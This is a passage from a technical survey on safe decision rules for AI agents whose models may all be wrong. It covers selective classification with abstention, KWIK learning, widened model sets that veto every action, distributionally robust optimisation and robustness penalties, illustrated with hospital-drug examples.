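- The front-runner's true rate is at most its rate on past cases plus σ.

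The best hypothesis is therefore within 2σ of the front-runner and survives. When all the survivors agree, the agent gives the same answer as the best hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every answer the agent gives, not only on average. The proof does not require any hypothesis to be true.

The margin can be very wide. For straight lines with δ at 5%, it is 33 percentage points with 10,000 past cases and 3.9 points with a million. A designer with a finite list of K hypotheses can use a simpler margin based on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error:

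2 × √(ln(2K/δ) / (2m)).

With 20 hypotheses and 10,000 past cases, the agent keeps every hypothesis whose error rate on those cases is within 3.7 percentage points of the lowest. If the lowest error rate is 5%, the agent keeps every hypothesis with an error rate of up to 8.7%.

An agent with infinitely many hypotheses can't check them one by one, but El-Yaniv and Wiener give an equivalent test for a single new case. The agent takes the hypothesis that best fits the past data and compares it with the best-fitting hypothesis that contradicts it on the new case. If the second fits almost as well as the first, the agent should abstain. El-Yaniv and Wiener call the difference between the two error rates the "disbelief index".

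Computing the index exactly is also hard, so they approximated it for linear classifiers on six medical datasets, with 100 training cases each. They compared this with the common method of abstaining on cases near the boundary between the two groups. At the same abstention rate, their method made fewer errors on five of the datasets and was indistinguishable from the common method on the sixth. On one dataset, the common method's error rate never fell below 8%, while theirs approached zero as it abstained more. However, they used the index only to rank the cases, so the experiment supports the ranking but doesn't test the guarantee. With 100 training cases, the margin exceeds 100 percentage points, so the theorem's strategy would have kept every hypothesis.

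Hashimoto, Yadlowsky and Duchi (2018), in *Derivative free optimization via repeated classification*, use an approximation that needs less computation. They refit a linear classifier many times with random weights on the data, exaggerate the differences between the fits, and answer only when all of them agree. About 62 fits are enough for their 95% guarantee. But their proof assumes that the true process belongs to the family they fit, an assumption the agnostic approach had removed.

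### The agent may never stop abstaining

In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, the share of cases on which the agent abstains is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

B × θ × (4σ)^β.

B and β limit how often a hypothesis can disagree with the best one, given how much less accurate it is. If its true error rate is x higher than the best one's, the two must disagree on at most B × x^β of cases. The disagreement coefficient θ limits disagreement across a group of hypotheses. If each hypothesis in the group disagrees with the best one on at most a share r of cases, then the cases where at least one of them disagrees with it make up at most θ × r of all cases. With B and β at 1, θ at 2 and a million past cases, the bound for straight lines is about 16%. With 10,000 cases it is above 100%, so it is of no use to the designer.

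Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017), in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, object to the condition on B and β. It assumes a single best hypothesis, and a standard justification for it requires the set to contain the best possible classifier of any kind. So the assumption that the set is good enough returns in the bound on abstentions, but the proof that the answers match the best hypothesis doesn't use it.

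They drop this condition, tighten the margin and prove that the agent abstains on at most θ × r₀ of cases, where

r₀ = 2R + 11A/m + 6 × √(A × R/m) and A = 4d × ln(16em/(dδ)).

R is the best hypothesis's true error rate. As the record grows, the terms containing m shrink to zero, but 2R remains. When the hypotheses are straight lines and R is 5%, r₀ is about 12% with a million cases and can't fall below 10% with any number of cases.

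Gelbhart and El-Yaniv show with an example that some permanent abstention is unavoidable. Suppose the right answer is always no. One hypothesis wrongly answers yes on 5% of cases, and another wrongly answers yes on a different 5%. They are equally good, so the agent can't rule out either one, however much data it has, and it has to abstain on the 10% of cases where they disagree.

### Up to one answer in eight can be wrong

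In that example, abstaining removes every error because each hypothesis is right where the other is wrong. If the hypotheses make the same mistakes, abstaining can raise the error rate among the remaining answers.

Suppose the best hypothesis errs on 5% of cases and the agent answers 40% of them. Out of 1,000 patients, the best hypothesis is wrong about 50 and the agent answers for 400. All 50 errors may be among those 400, because the agent abstains where its hypotheses disagree, not where they are wrong. Then 50/400, or 12.5%, of its answers are wrong. In general, the error rate among the answers can be as high as

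best hypothesis's error rate / share of cases answered.

If the agent answered for only 100 patients, half its answers could be wrong. The promise would still hold, because the best hypothesis would make the same errors on those patients.

The best hypothesis may also make the most serious errors, since "best" here means making the fewest errors, however serious they are. Suppose 1% of patients are allergic to the new drug. Hypothesis 1 recommends it to all of them and misjudges another 2% of patients, so it errs on 3%. Hypothesis 2 is right about every allergic patient but wrongly withholds the drug from 6% of patients. While the agent keeps both hypotheses, it abstains on allergic patients because the two disagree about them. After about 9,700 past cases, the simpler margin falls below the 3-point gap between their error rates. The agent soon drops hypothesis 2 and starts recommending the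 drug to allergic patients, so more data have made it more dangerous, as with the guardrail that converged on the nearest theory.

A designer who knows which errors are dangerous can give them more weight. El-Yaniv and Wiener note that their results extend to other ways of scoring errors. If recommending the drug to an allergic patient counts as 1 and any other error as 0.01, the average scores are 0.0102 for hypothesis 1 and 0.0006 for hypothesis 2, so hypothesis 2 is now the best. The agent needs about 95,000 cases before it can drop hypothesis 1, but until then it abstains on allergic patients.

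### Learners that must say "I don't know"

The results above assume that past and future cases come from the same source. This is often false for an agent that acts, because its actions influence which cases come up. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines KWIK learning, which doesn't need this assumption. An adversary may choose the cases in any order. The learner either gives an answer, which must be accurate, or outputs "I don't know" and then sees the correct answer. The designer must prove a limit on the number of "I don't know" outputs.

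The same unanimity rule works for a finite set of K hypotheses without noise. Whenever the surviving hypotheses disagree, the learner outputs "I don't know", and the correct answer eliminates at least one of them. The learner can therefore output "I don't know" at most K − 1 times.

In one example, one guest at a bar starts fights and another prevents them. A fight breaks out whenever the first is present without the second. With four guests, there are 12 hypotheses about who plays which role, so the learner outputs "I don't know" at most 11 times. If one of the hypotheses is true, all the learner's other predictions are correct.

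The guarantee fails if the true pattern is not among the 12, for example if Ann and Ben both start fights, Cal prevents fights, and Dan does neither.

| Night | Guests | Hypotheses left | Learner's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, Dan | 12 | I don't know | Fight |
| 2 | Ann | 4 | I don't know | Fight |
| 3 | Ann, Cal | 2 | I don't know | No fight |
| 4 | Ben | 1 | No fight | Fight |

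After the third night, the only hypothesis left is that Ann starts fights and Cal prevents them, so the learner never outputs "I don't know" again. In this framework it sees the correct answer only after an "I don't know", so it never discovers its mistake about Ben. If it also checked its confident predictions against what happened, it would rule out the last hypothesis on the fourth night and learn that the true pattern was missing from the set.

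Li and colleagues require the cap on "don't knows" to hold even when the truth is missing from the set, but they don't require the answers to be accurate in that case. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) extends KWIK to a finite set of environments with random outcomes. Its learner answers only when it estimates that its prediction error is small enough, but the guarantee again requires the true environment to be in the set.

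### "I don't know" when every model is slightly wrong

Li and colleagues left open how to adapt KWIK to a set that doesn't contain the true model. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) address this problem in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* by allowing the models some error. They show that a learner that is efficient in this setting still leads to an efficient agent for problems with many steps, but that learning can be substantially slower, even for simple problems.

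For example, suppose observations have no noise, each model predicts a number, and at least one model is always within D of the true value. The learner can drop a model only when its prediction misses an observed value by more than D. When all the remaining predictions lie within 2D of each other, the learner answers with the midpoint of the highest and lowest.

1. The learner never drops the good model.
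2. If the predictions spread over more than 2D, the observed value can't be within D of both extremes. Each "don't know" therefore eliminates at least one model, and there are at most K − 1 of them.
3. The midpoint is within D of the good model's prediction, which is within D of the truth. Every answer is therefore within 2D of the truth.

If the predictions are recovery rates and D is 3 patients in 100, every answer is within 6 in 100. But the designer has to know D. If the designer sets it too low, the learner may drop the good model and then give confident answers with no limit on their error.

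*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) studies learners that face a mixture of ordinary cases and cases chosen by an adversary. If some hypothesis is perfect, the learner can rely on every correct answer it sees. With noise or a misspecified model, it can't rely on any single observation, so it is hard to decide when to drop a hypothesis. Heinzler proves error guarantees for a simple class of hypotheses that answer yes above some threshold and no below it.

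Other researchers give up the promise about each answer and limit the learner's total loss instead. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) assigns a loss to each error and each abstention, and studies regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best competitor in its class. This doesn't require a perfect hypothesis. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) quotes a similar result for learners that always answer. If the best hypothesis makes b errors in T cases, the learner makes about b + √(L × T), ignoring smaller terms and logarithmic factors, where L is at most log₂ K for K hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses, a million cases and a best hypothesis that errs on 5% of them, this is about 53,000 errors. The best hypothesis makes 50,000 errors, so the regret is only about 3,000.

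Abstaining can also help a learner approach the best hypothesis in the set faster. When the set lacks the best possible classifier, the gap between the learner's error and the best hypothesis's error may shrink only in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of training examples. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions*, show that the gap can shrink at close to the faster rate of 1/m if the penalty for abstaining is slightly lower than the expected penalty for guessing at random. With 100 times as much data, the gap then shrinks by a factor of about 100 instead of 10.

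### When the best model is good enough

Matching the best model is most useful when the designer can measure how good that model is. The best hypothesis's true error rate is very probably no higher than the front-runner's error rate on past cases plus σ. With 20 hypotheses, 10,000 past cases and a front-runner that errs on 5% of them, this limit is 6.8%, using the σ from the simpler margin. An agent that answers 40% of cases then gets at most about 17% of its answers wrong.

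That is a poor guarantee, and a direct test usually gives a better one. Suppose the hospital runs the finished agent on 1,000 new patients, and it answers 400 of the cases and gets 8 wrong. The hospital can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3.6% of the agent's answers are wrong. This bound doesn't depend on the hypotheses, but future patients have to resemble those in the test. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) discusses a related design, the bounded-improvement model, in which the designer sets the highest acceptable error rate among the answers and the classifier answers as many cases as it can within that limit.

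Whether 3.6% is acceptable depends on the alternative. If doctors would misjudge 10% of the same 400 patients, the hospital has a good reason to use the agent, provided the agent's errors aren't more harmful than the doctors'. The comparison has to cover the same patients because the agent may answer only the easy cases.

The promise also suits systems that imitate a trusted person. *Reliable prediction* considers a system that predicts a human's answers when its predictions are reliable and otherwise collects more training data. If the best model in the set almost always agrees with the human, matching it is nearly as good as asking the human.

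Planning needs more than a model that predicts past data well. *Agnostic System Identification* (2012) studies agents that learn a model of a system and use it to choose their actions. Its guarantee holds even if the true system is outside the set, provided that some model in the set predicts well and the data cover the situations a good policy would reach. A hospital with no data on a new drug can't meet the second requirement.

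For rare but serious harms, even the best model in the set is often not accurate enough. Suppose a safety claim allows one wrong answer in 1,000 and the agent answers 40% of cases. The best model can support this claim on its own only if it errs on at most 4 cases in 10,000. Testing the claim directly would require about 3,000 answers without an error.

An agent can keep this promise and still do badly. In the earlier example with three optimistic models, even the model closest to the truth favours action A, so an agent that matches the best model takes A and loses 10 on average. Abstaining more readily wouldn't help, because all three models favour A.

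## Widen the set and find when one model blocks every action

A designer who suspects that all the models err in the same direction can widen the set by adding models or by putting a margin of error around each one. A wider set covers more possible truths, but it also contains more pessimistic models, any one of which can block an action under the unanimity rule.

### How large the margin has to be

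Suppose the truth lies within total variation distance e of some model in the set. Call the gap between an action's best and worst outcomes its range. The action's true value then differs from that model's estimate by at most

e × range.

This is because turning the model's distribution into the true one requires moving a total probability of at most e between outcomes. The average changes most when all of that probability moves from the best outcome to the worst.

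A widened unanimity rule keeps the original models and adds every distribution within e of each. If the agent knows the status quo's exact value, the rule permits an action only when its lowest predicted gain exceeds e × range. If the status quo is equally uncertain and has the same range, a model in the widened set may underestimate the action and overestimate the status quo, so the required margin can reach 2e × range. For example, if every original model of a new drug predicts at least 12 extra recoveries per 100 patients, the rule permits the drug when e is below 0.12 in the first case, but e may have to be below 0.06 in the second. The margin need not double when one cause shifts both options together, as in the earlier example from Petrik and colleagues.

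Action A gains 20 or loses 80, so its range is 100. Its lowest predicted gain is 4, so the widened rule blocks it once e reaches 0.04. Action B has a range of 10 and a lowest predicted gain of 1, so the rule blocks it once e reaches 0.10.

The true failure chance of A is 0.30, which is 0.14 above the nearest model's 0.16. If e is at least 0.04 but less than 0.14, the widened set still excludes the truth, but the agent rejects A because it needs only one model under which A doesn't gain. At 0.14 the set contains the true failure chance of A, but by then the rule also blocks B, whose true gain is 1.5. A designer who widens the set until it contains the truth therefore gets an agent that does nothing.

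A separate margin for each action would avoid this. The truth about B lies only 0.05 from the set, so margins of 0.14 for A and 0.05 for B are wide enough to include the truth about both actions and still let the agent choose B. But the designer would have to know that the models of A deserve less trust, and can't learn this from the three original models.

The range also has to include outcomes that no model lists. If A could cause a loss of 1,000, its range would be 1,020 and the rule would block it once e reached about 0.004. One remote outcome can therefore make the rule block an action even when the margin is tiny.

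### Small errors add up over many steps

An agent that plans ahead uses its model at every step, so small errors can add up to a large error in the plan's estimated value. The simulation lemma is the standard bound on that error. Lobel and Parr (2024) prove the tightest possible version in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

They use a discount factor γ, which makes each reward count slightly less for every step of delay. If the model gets the rewards right and its prediction of the next situation is always within total variation distance e of the truth, then the error, as a share of the highest possible value, is at most

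γe / (1 − γ + γe).

With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.001, this is about 9%. Suppose a machine earns 1 a day while it works. The model assumes the machine never breaks, but each day it has a 0.1% chance of breaking for good. The model values the machine at 100, but its true value is about 91. Lobel and Parr use a pair of environments like this to show that no smaller bound is possible.

The older version of the lemma gives γe/(1 − γ), or 9.9% here. The two bounds differ more for larger errors. At e = 0.01, the older bound is 99% and the new one is about 50%. The older proof in effect adds another e of misplaced probability at every step, even after nearly all of the probability is misplaced. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap, which is at least (1 − e)^t after t steps.

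A better planning method won't remove the problem. According to *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the best one can hope for in general is error that grows in proportion to the length of the plan.

At a discount of 0.99 and a per-step error of 0.001, a new policy must beat the status quo by about 9% of the highest possible value if the status quo's value is known. If that value is equally uncertain, the margin can reach 18%. To reduce the 9% margin to 1%, the designer needs a per-step error of about 0.0001.

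Such accuracy takes a great deal of data. Petrik and colleagues calculate margins from a general bound on sampling error. In terms of total variation distance, the margin is

½ × √(2 × ln(k × 2^S / δ) / N),

where S is the number of possible situations, k is the number of combinations of situation and action, N is the number of observations of each combination, and δ is the accepted chance that the truth falls outside. With ten situations, one action in each and 95% confidence, a margin of 0.0001 takes about 600 million observations of each situation. A bound designed for a particular problem might need far fewer, but a generic one makes long plans look hopeless.

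### The total veto

In the limiting case, widening the set stops the agent from acting at all. This happens when, for every untried action a, the set contains a disaster model that predicts the results of the status quo exactly as well as some other model the agent keeps, but predicts the worst possible result for a. One such model is an event-punishing variant, which copies another model until the first use of a and predicts the lowest reward from then on.

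1. Until the agent tries a, its record contains only results of the status quo.
2. The disaster model gave that record the same probability as the model it resembles, so no amount of data counts against it in particular.
3. The disaster model rates a below the status quo, so the unanimity rule forbids a.
4. The action a therefore stays untried, and the argument starts again from step 1.

The agent keeps the status quo for ever. One disaster model is enough if it makes every untried action disastrous.

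Replacing unanimity with another rule does not help if the designer wants the same guarantee without assumptions. Suppose a rule, possibly a randomized one, guarantees no expected loss against the status quo in any environment, and an agent following it leaves the status quo with probability p in some environment. The guarantee must also hold in a second environment, where the status quo gives exactly the same results but every other action gives the worst possible one. The agent sees the same kind of data in both environments until it first leaves the status quo, so it also leaves with probability p in the second. Leaving there causes a loss that the agent can't recover later, because no action is better than the status quo. The guarantee therefore holds only if p is zero.

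The same argument applies to a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. If a rule has at most a 5% chance, in every environment, of ever taking an action worse than the status quo, then it has at most a 5% chance of ever leaving the status quo in any environment.

If the designer assumes a link between the status quo and the other actions, like the earlier one between doses of a drug, the proof no longer applies. But the agent's freedom to act then depends on that assumption.

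### What an assumption buys

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, study this problem for public policies that follow a fixed formula. Such a formula always treats people of the same kind the same way, so the records never show how the alternative would have worked for them.

In one example, people have two yes-or-no features, and the existing policy takes action 1 only for people with both. Without restrictions on the unseen results, the method can only learn the existing policy. Ben-Michael and colleagues then assume that each feature shifts the outcome by a fixed amount. Suppose that under action 0, good outcomes occur for 50% of people with neither feature, 60% with only the first and 65% with only the second. The assumption implies 75% for people with both. If fewer than 75% of them have good outcomes under action 1, the method switches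 them to action 0. It still can't switch the other three groups to action 1, because even with the assumption, the data don't limit how badly action 1 could work for them.

Another example has one feature with many levels, and the existing policy takes action 1 from level 10 upwards. Outcomes are assumed to change only by a limited amount from one level to the next. The safe policy extends action 1 down to level 4, which improves welfare by 2.5%. The best possible policy takes action 1 at every level and improves welfare by 4.2%.

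They also applied the method to 1,891 court cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a scoring system helps judges decide on release before trial. One part of the system flags people at higher risk of a new violent crime. The method found a safe improvement, flagging fewer people, when the researchers set the harm of such a crime low enough, but kept the existing rule when they set it high. It also kept the existing rule for recommending cash bail, because the data were too noisy to support a change. The restriction that stops one model from blocking every change can itself be misspecified, and the safety guarantee holds only if the true relation between actions and outcomes satisfies it.

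### Extreme models in statistics

Statisticians ran into the same problem when they tried to start from complete ignorance. One way to do this is to keep every possible set of starting beliefs and update each by Bayes's rule, but the statistician Peter Walley proved that a person who does so learns nothing from any amount of data. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) shows that a popular compromise also often fails.

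The compromise, called near-ignorance, leaves open the probability of each single outcome, but does not leave everything open. It allows learning from perfect observations, but even a tiny chance of observation error can prevent it. Suppose a medical test sometimes gives a false positive. Each positive result then raises the odds that a disease is common by only a limited factor. But the set contains starting beliefs arbitrarily close to certainty that nobody is ill, so after any number of positive results, there are still some under which every positive is best explained as an error. Piatti and colleagues trace the failure to these extreme beliefs, and note that removing them means giving up near-ignorance.

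*Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results* (2022) describes Walley's way of limiting the influence of disaster models. Each starting belief in the set puts weight 1 − ε on one fixed reference belief and ε on an arbitrary one. The arbitrary one can still be a disaster model, but it starts with a weight of only ε.

For action A, with the most pessimistic of the three original models as the reference, the calculation is the same as the earlier one for the probability that the truth is missing, so the agent takes A only if ε is below about 4.8%. This limit assumes that the disaster model and the reference fit the record equally well. If the disaster model fits ten times better, a starting weight of 1% grows to about 9%, which is enough to block A. This seems right, since the agent should trust a reference model less when it fits badly. However,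 the guarantee depends on ε, which the designer chose.

### Maxmin and supermajority on the same widened set

The next table compares the rules on the three original models of A and B, each widened by the same margin. The status quo is worth exactly 0. Under the two-thirds rule, a model supports an action only if the action gains under every distribution within the margin around that model.

| Margin e | Unanimity permits | Maxmin picks | Two-thirds rule permits |
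|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A and B | A | A and B |
| 0.035 | A and B | B | A and B |
| 0.05 | B | B | A and B |
| 0.08 | B | B | B |
| 0.15 | neither | status quo | B |

The maxmin rule drops A first. Its floor for A falls by 1 for every 0.01 of margin and its floor for B by only 0.1, so B has the higher floor once e passes 0.033. A small margin therefore keeps maxmin from choosing the action that is more sensitive to error, as it did earlier.

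The two-thirds rule needs a wider margin than unanimity does to reject A. But at e = 0.15, where the set contains the truth and unanimity permits no action, the two-thirds rule still permits B. By the earlier vote-counting argument, the two-thirds rule never permits a losing action if at least two of the three models lie within e of the truth. For B, all three models are within 0.05 of the truth, so this guarantee applies. For A, the guarantee applies only once e reaches 0.16, although the rule starts rejecting A at 0.06.

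The rules differ more when the set holds every possible distribution over an action's outcomes. The maxmin rule then ignores probabilities and compares only each action's worst outcome. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes this in showing that the problem reduces to an older kind of worst-case planning. The worst outcome is −80 for A and −4 for B, so an agent with a status quo worth exactly 0 keeps it. But if the status quo could itself lead to a loss of 50, however improbable, the maxmin agent would switch to B. Maxmin can therefore leave the status quo where unanimity can't, but it does so without considering how likely either loss is. If some model also predicts the worst possible result for every action, including the status quo, then all the actions have the same worst case and maxmin can't rank them.

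A supermajority rule can overrule disaster models if their total weight is small. With a 90% threshold and a disaster model of weight 0.05 for each action, no single disaster model can block a change that the other models favour. Whether the agent acts then depends on the weights the designer chose, because data from the status quo never shift the odds between a disaster model and the model it copies. If the odds start at 19 to 1 against the disaster model, they stay there until someone tries the action. By the proof above, an agent that can act under this rule risks a loss in some environment.

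### Sets that miss the truth on purpose

Operations researchers have studied this trade-off under the name distributionally robust optimisation. They typically start from one distribution, the centre, and choose the decision with the lowest worst-case expected loss over all distributions within some radius of it. This is the maxmin rule with losses in place of values. A larger radius gives more protection but lowers the expected payoff, as *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint* (2019) explains. The paper adds that if the centre is guessed wrongly, the confidence level attached to a radius may mean nothing.

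Many of these methods use the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the probability moved by how far it moves. Moving 1% of probability from a demand of 100 units to one of 110 gives a distance of 0.1, and moving it to 1,000 gives 9. If a cost changes by at most L per unit of demand, an error of r in this distance changes the expected cost by at most L × r. This bound replaces e × range.

The set is usually centred on the collected data, with equal weight on each observation. To contain the truth with high probability, its radius can shrink no faster than about n^(−1/d), where n is the number of observations and d is the number of quantities in each. This rate applies when d is above 2. With ten quantities, halving the radius takes about 1,000 times as much data.

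Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proves that a much smaller radius is enough. With high probability, the true cost of every decision under consideration is at most its worst-case cost over the smaller set, plus a term of order 1/n, where n is the number of observations. The radius shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as much data. Ignoring constant factors, 10,000 observations of ten quantities give a radius of 0.01, compared with 0.4 for a set that contains the truth.

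The smaller set works because the designer only needs accurate expected costs, which are much easier to estimate than the full distribution of ten quantities. For suitable cost functions, the worst-case expected cost over the set is roughly the average cost in the data plus the radius times a measure of how sharply the cost can vary. For one decision, the error in that average shrinks like 1/√n, so a radius of that order covers it. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) points out that for a related kind of set, the guarantee can hold even when the set has zero chance of containing the truth.

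With actions A and B, a margin of 0.05 likewise prevented the loss from A, although the widened set still didn't contain the truth. However, Gao assumes that the data are independent draws from the true distribution and puts conditions on the losses. The small radius protects against an unlucky sample, but not against a hospital whose patients differ from those in the trial or a drug that nobody has taken.

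Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, lets one statistical model predict the centre and another the radius. When the set misses the truth with probability η, the average excess cost over the best decision is at most

2L × average radius + largest possible excess cost × η.

If L is 1, the average radius 0.5, the largest excess 100 and η 5%, the two terms are 1 and 5. Shrinking the radius would then help little, and would do harm if it led to more misses. In tests on stock control and investment portfolios, Guo found that calibrated sets could be more reliable but were not automatically smaller and did not automatically lead to better decisions. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses extra data to correct the predicted distribution itself. Under its assumptions, the radius needed to contain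 the truth shrinks to zero as those data accumulate.

### Move the centre instead of stretching the set

When every model in a family is wrong, a set centred on the family's best guess may have to be very wide to reach the truth. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, argue that this makes decisions too cautious, because a stretched set takes in many pessimistic distributions that are unlikely to occur. Their method, DRO-RoBAS, moves the centre closer to the truth:

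1. Generate many plausible versions of the true distribution by giving the observations random weights.
2. For each version, find the model in the family that is closest to it.
3. Average the predictions of all these models and use the result as the centre.

They measure closeness by the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of many smooth functions under two distributions and takes the largest difference. A few extreme observations have little effect on it, but they can change an ordinary Bayesian estimate a lot.

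Dellaporta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the distance from this centre to the truth is at most the distance from the family to the truth plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n. When this bound holds, a radius of that size ensures that the worst-case cost is at least the true cost. The distance from the family to the truth doesn't shrink with more data, and the designer has to estimate it. Moving the centre therefore removes only the extra distance that a fragile estimate adds.

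One test of DRO-RoBAS involves a seller who must order stock before knowing the demand. Each unsold unit costs 3 and each unit of unmet demand costs 8. The seller has 20 past observations and assumes that demand has a single peak, but it has two. Standard Bayesian estimates settled between the peaks, so their sets needed a very large radius to include the true distribution, which led to costly, conservative orders. DRO-RoBAS did better than these methods but did not clearly beat a set centred on the raw data, which doesn't use the single-peak assumption. With one product, the raw-data set had a slightly lower average cost for most small radii, though DRO-RoBAS had less variable costs. With five products, the raw-data set had a lower average cost and less variable costs.

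The researchers contaminated 10% or 20% of the training data with outliers and then tested the decisions on clean data. In the stock problem, DRO-RoBAS balanced average cost and variability better than the other methods. In a portfolio problem with five assets and 100 observations, the outliers hardly affected DRO-RoBAS, while every other method got worse. With no contamination, the standard Bayesian sets did better in the stock problem. DRO-RoBAS also takes more computation.

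The contamination tests treat outliers as mistakes, but for a cautious agent an outlier may be the first sign of a real harm. A method that resists extreme observations would treat three liver failures among 300 patients as noise, and a centre that gives them too little weight needs a larger radius to stay safe. Moving the centre also requires data about the action in question. Records of A's failures could bring the centre near the true 0.30, so that the agent rejected A with a small margin and kept B, but an untried action has no such records.

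### Widen only where it matters

A set wide enough to contain the truth may also contain many irrelevant distributions. *Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2023) proposes using known structure to exclude the implausible ones. Petrik and colleagues did something similar for their battery problem. Physics predicts well how the battery charges and discharges, so they put a margin only on how prices move between ten levels, instead of on all 1,000 combinations of situation and action.

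This makes the margin much smaller. If 10,000 observations are spread evenly over ten price levels, each level has 1,000, and the formula above gives a margin of about 0.08. If they are spread over 1,000 combinations instead, each has only ten, and the margin is above 1, which excludes nothing. When the uncertainty varied from one situation to another, their method kept the existing policy where the model was poor and changed it where the model was good, so a veto in one situation did not block changes in the others.

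A designer can also widen only the predictions of harm, while predictions about recovery can keep a narrow margin. The hospital refuses any drug with more than a 0.5% risk of liver failure. If it adds a margin of 0.01 in total variation distance to every model, it will refuse all drugs, even one with a predicted risk of zero, because the widened set always contains a distribution with a risk of at least 1%. A margin that multiplies the predicted risk is more useful. If the true risk may be ten times the prediction, the hospital refuses a drug with a predicted risk of 0.1% but accepts one with 0.02%. This margin gives no protection against a harm that the models leave out, because ten times zero is zero.

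For a long plan, it can help to predict the final result directly instead of simulating each step. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) compares these two ways for an AI agent to choose between options. A simulator that predicts each of H steps with an error of e may be off by H × e at the end, so 100 steps with an error of 0.001 can add up to an error of 0.1. A model that predicts the final reward directly makes only one error, however many steps there are. A hospital could likewise predict the chance of liver failure over an entire course of treatment without modelling every day of it. However, the direct model needs records of complete courses, and its single error may be larger than the simulator's error for one step.

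The remaining approach is to leave some features of the world unspecified. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, let each model assign a set of distributions to an action. A robot's model might give exact probabilities for its own movements but only a range of possibilities for how people will behave. A model counts as true if the world always stays within the ranges it allows, even if people change their behaviour in response to the robot, and several models can be true at once. Appel and Kosoy argue that this condition is much easier to satisfy than exact realizability. They also object to guarantees based on a uniform distance from the truth, because realistic approximations are often accurate only in particular regions.

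An agent can avoid a veto by choosing different actions for different groups. Suppose a drug cures 80 in 100 patients with healthy kidneys and 30 in 100 with kidney disease, while the existing treatment cures 55 in 100 of either group. The hospital's models allow any share of patients to have kidney disease. If everyone has to get the same treatment, the unanimity rule blocks the drug, because the drug is worse whenever more than half the patients have kidney disease. But if the hospital gives the drug only to patients with healthy kidneys, those patients gain 25 recoveries per 100 whatever the share is. The hospital can do this only because its models include kidney disease.

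Appel and Kosoy give a regret guarantee. Over many rounds, the agent's average reward approaches or exceeds the highest floor that any true model in its class provides. The class must still contain a model that is true in their weaker sense, and they don't offer an efficient algorithm. The guarantee also allows losses while the agent learns by trying actions.

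## Let the guarantee weaken with distance from the set

With a margin of error, every distribution inside the margin counts in full against an action, however implausible it is, and the guarantee ends just outside the margin. The alternative is to consider every possible truth but give each less weight the farther it is from the model set, so that the guarantee weakens with distance.

### Put a price on distance

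Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues propose such a rule for people who suspect that all their models are wrong. Each action gets a score:

score(a) = minimum over all distributions p of [expected value of a under p + λ × D(p)].

D(p) is the KL divergence of p from the nearest model in the set, and λ is the penalty per unit of divergence. The agent picks the action with the highest score. One can imagine an opponent who chooses the worst distribution for the agent but is penalized for moving away from the models. A high λ means little concern about misspecification. Lanzani's agent has the same kind of penalty but divides by λ, so a high λ means more concern in that case.

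With a single model, this is the robustness penalty that Hansen and Sargent adapted from control theory. They also proposed the version for several models. To compute it, the agent works out a penalised value under each model and takes the lowest:

score(a) = minimum over models m of [−λ × log(average of e^(−payoff/λ) under m)].

This formula involves only the models in the set, so the agent doesn't have to search through all the other distributions. When λ is large compared with the payoffs, the penalised value is close to the expected payoff minus the payoff's variance divided by 2λ, so actions with widely spread payoffs lose the most value.

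### The conditions behind the rule

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive the general form of the rule from conditions on preferences. They start from the two conditions that Gilboa and colleagues used to link unanimity and maxmin. The main additions are, in plain words:

- If every model is certain that two actions will have the same result, the agent is indifferent between them.
- If an action's expected payoff under some model is below a sure payoff, the agent takes the sure payoff. This also applies to mixtures of the models, but to no other distribution.
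- Removing models from the set never overturns a ranking that the whole set supported.
- If one action ranks at least as high as another under each model separately, it does so under the whole set.
- If the agent mixes two actions with the same sure payoff in the same proportion, the size of that payoff doesn't affect which mixture ranks higher.

Under some technical conditions, these hold exactly when the agent scores actions as above, using some measure of distance from the models, such as KL divergence.

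The last condition is a weak form of the independence axiom of standard decision theory, which requires the ranking of two actions to stay the same when both are mixed with any third action. If the ranking that the whole set supports satisfies the full axiom, the rule reduces to maxmin on the original set. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues therefore describe a maxmin agent as neutral towards misspecification, meaning that it acts as if one of its models were right even if it knows that none of them is.

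### A guarantee for every truth

The score comes with a guarantee, and the proof is short. The score is a minimum over all distributions, and the true environment t is one of them. So

score(a) ≤ V_t(a) + λ × D(t),

and therefore

V_t(a) ≥ score(a) − λ × D(t).

The inequality holds whether or not t is in the set. If t is in the set, D(t) is zero and the score is a lower bound. The inequality also holds for all actions at once, so the agent doesn't weaken it by picking the action with the highest score.

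Actions A and B from the earlier example show how much depends on the weight given to distance from the set. Model 1 gives both actions their highest chance of failure (0.16 for A and 0.50 for B), so it determines both scores. The status quo is worth exactly 0.

| Price λ | Score of A | Score of B | Agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4 | 1 | A |
| 400 | 2.2 | 0.97 | A |
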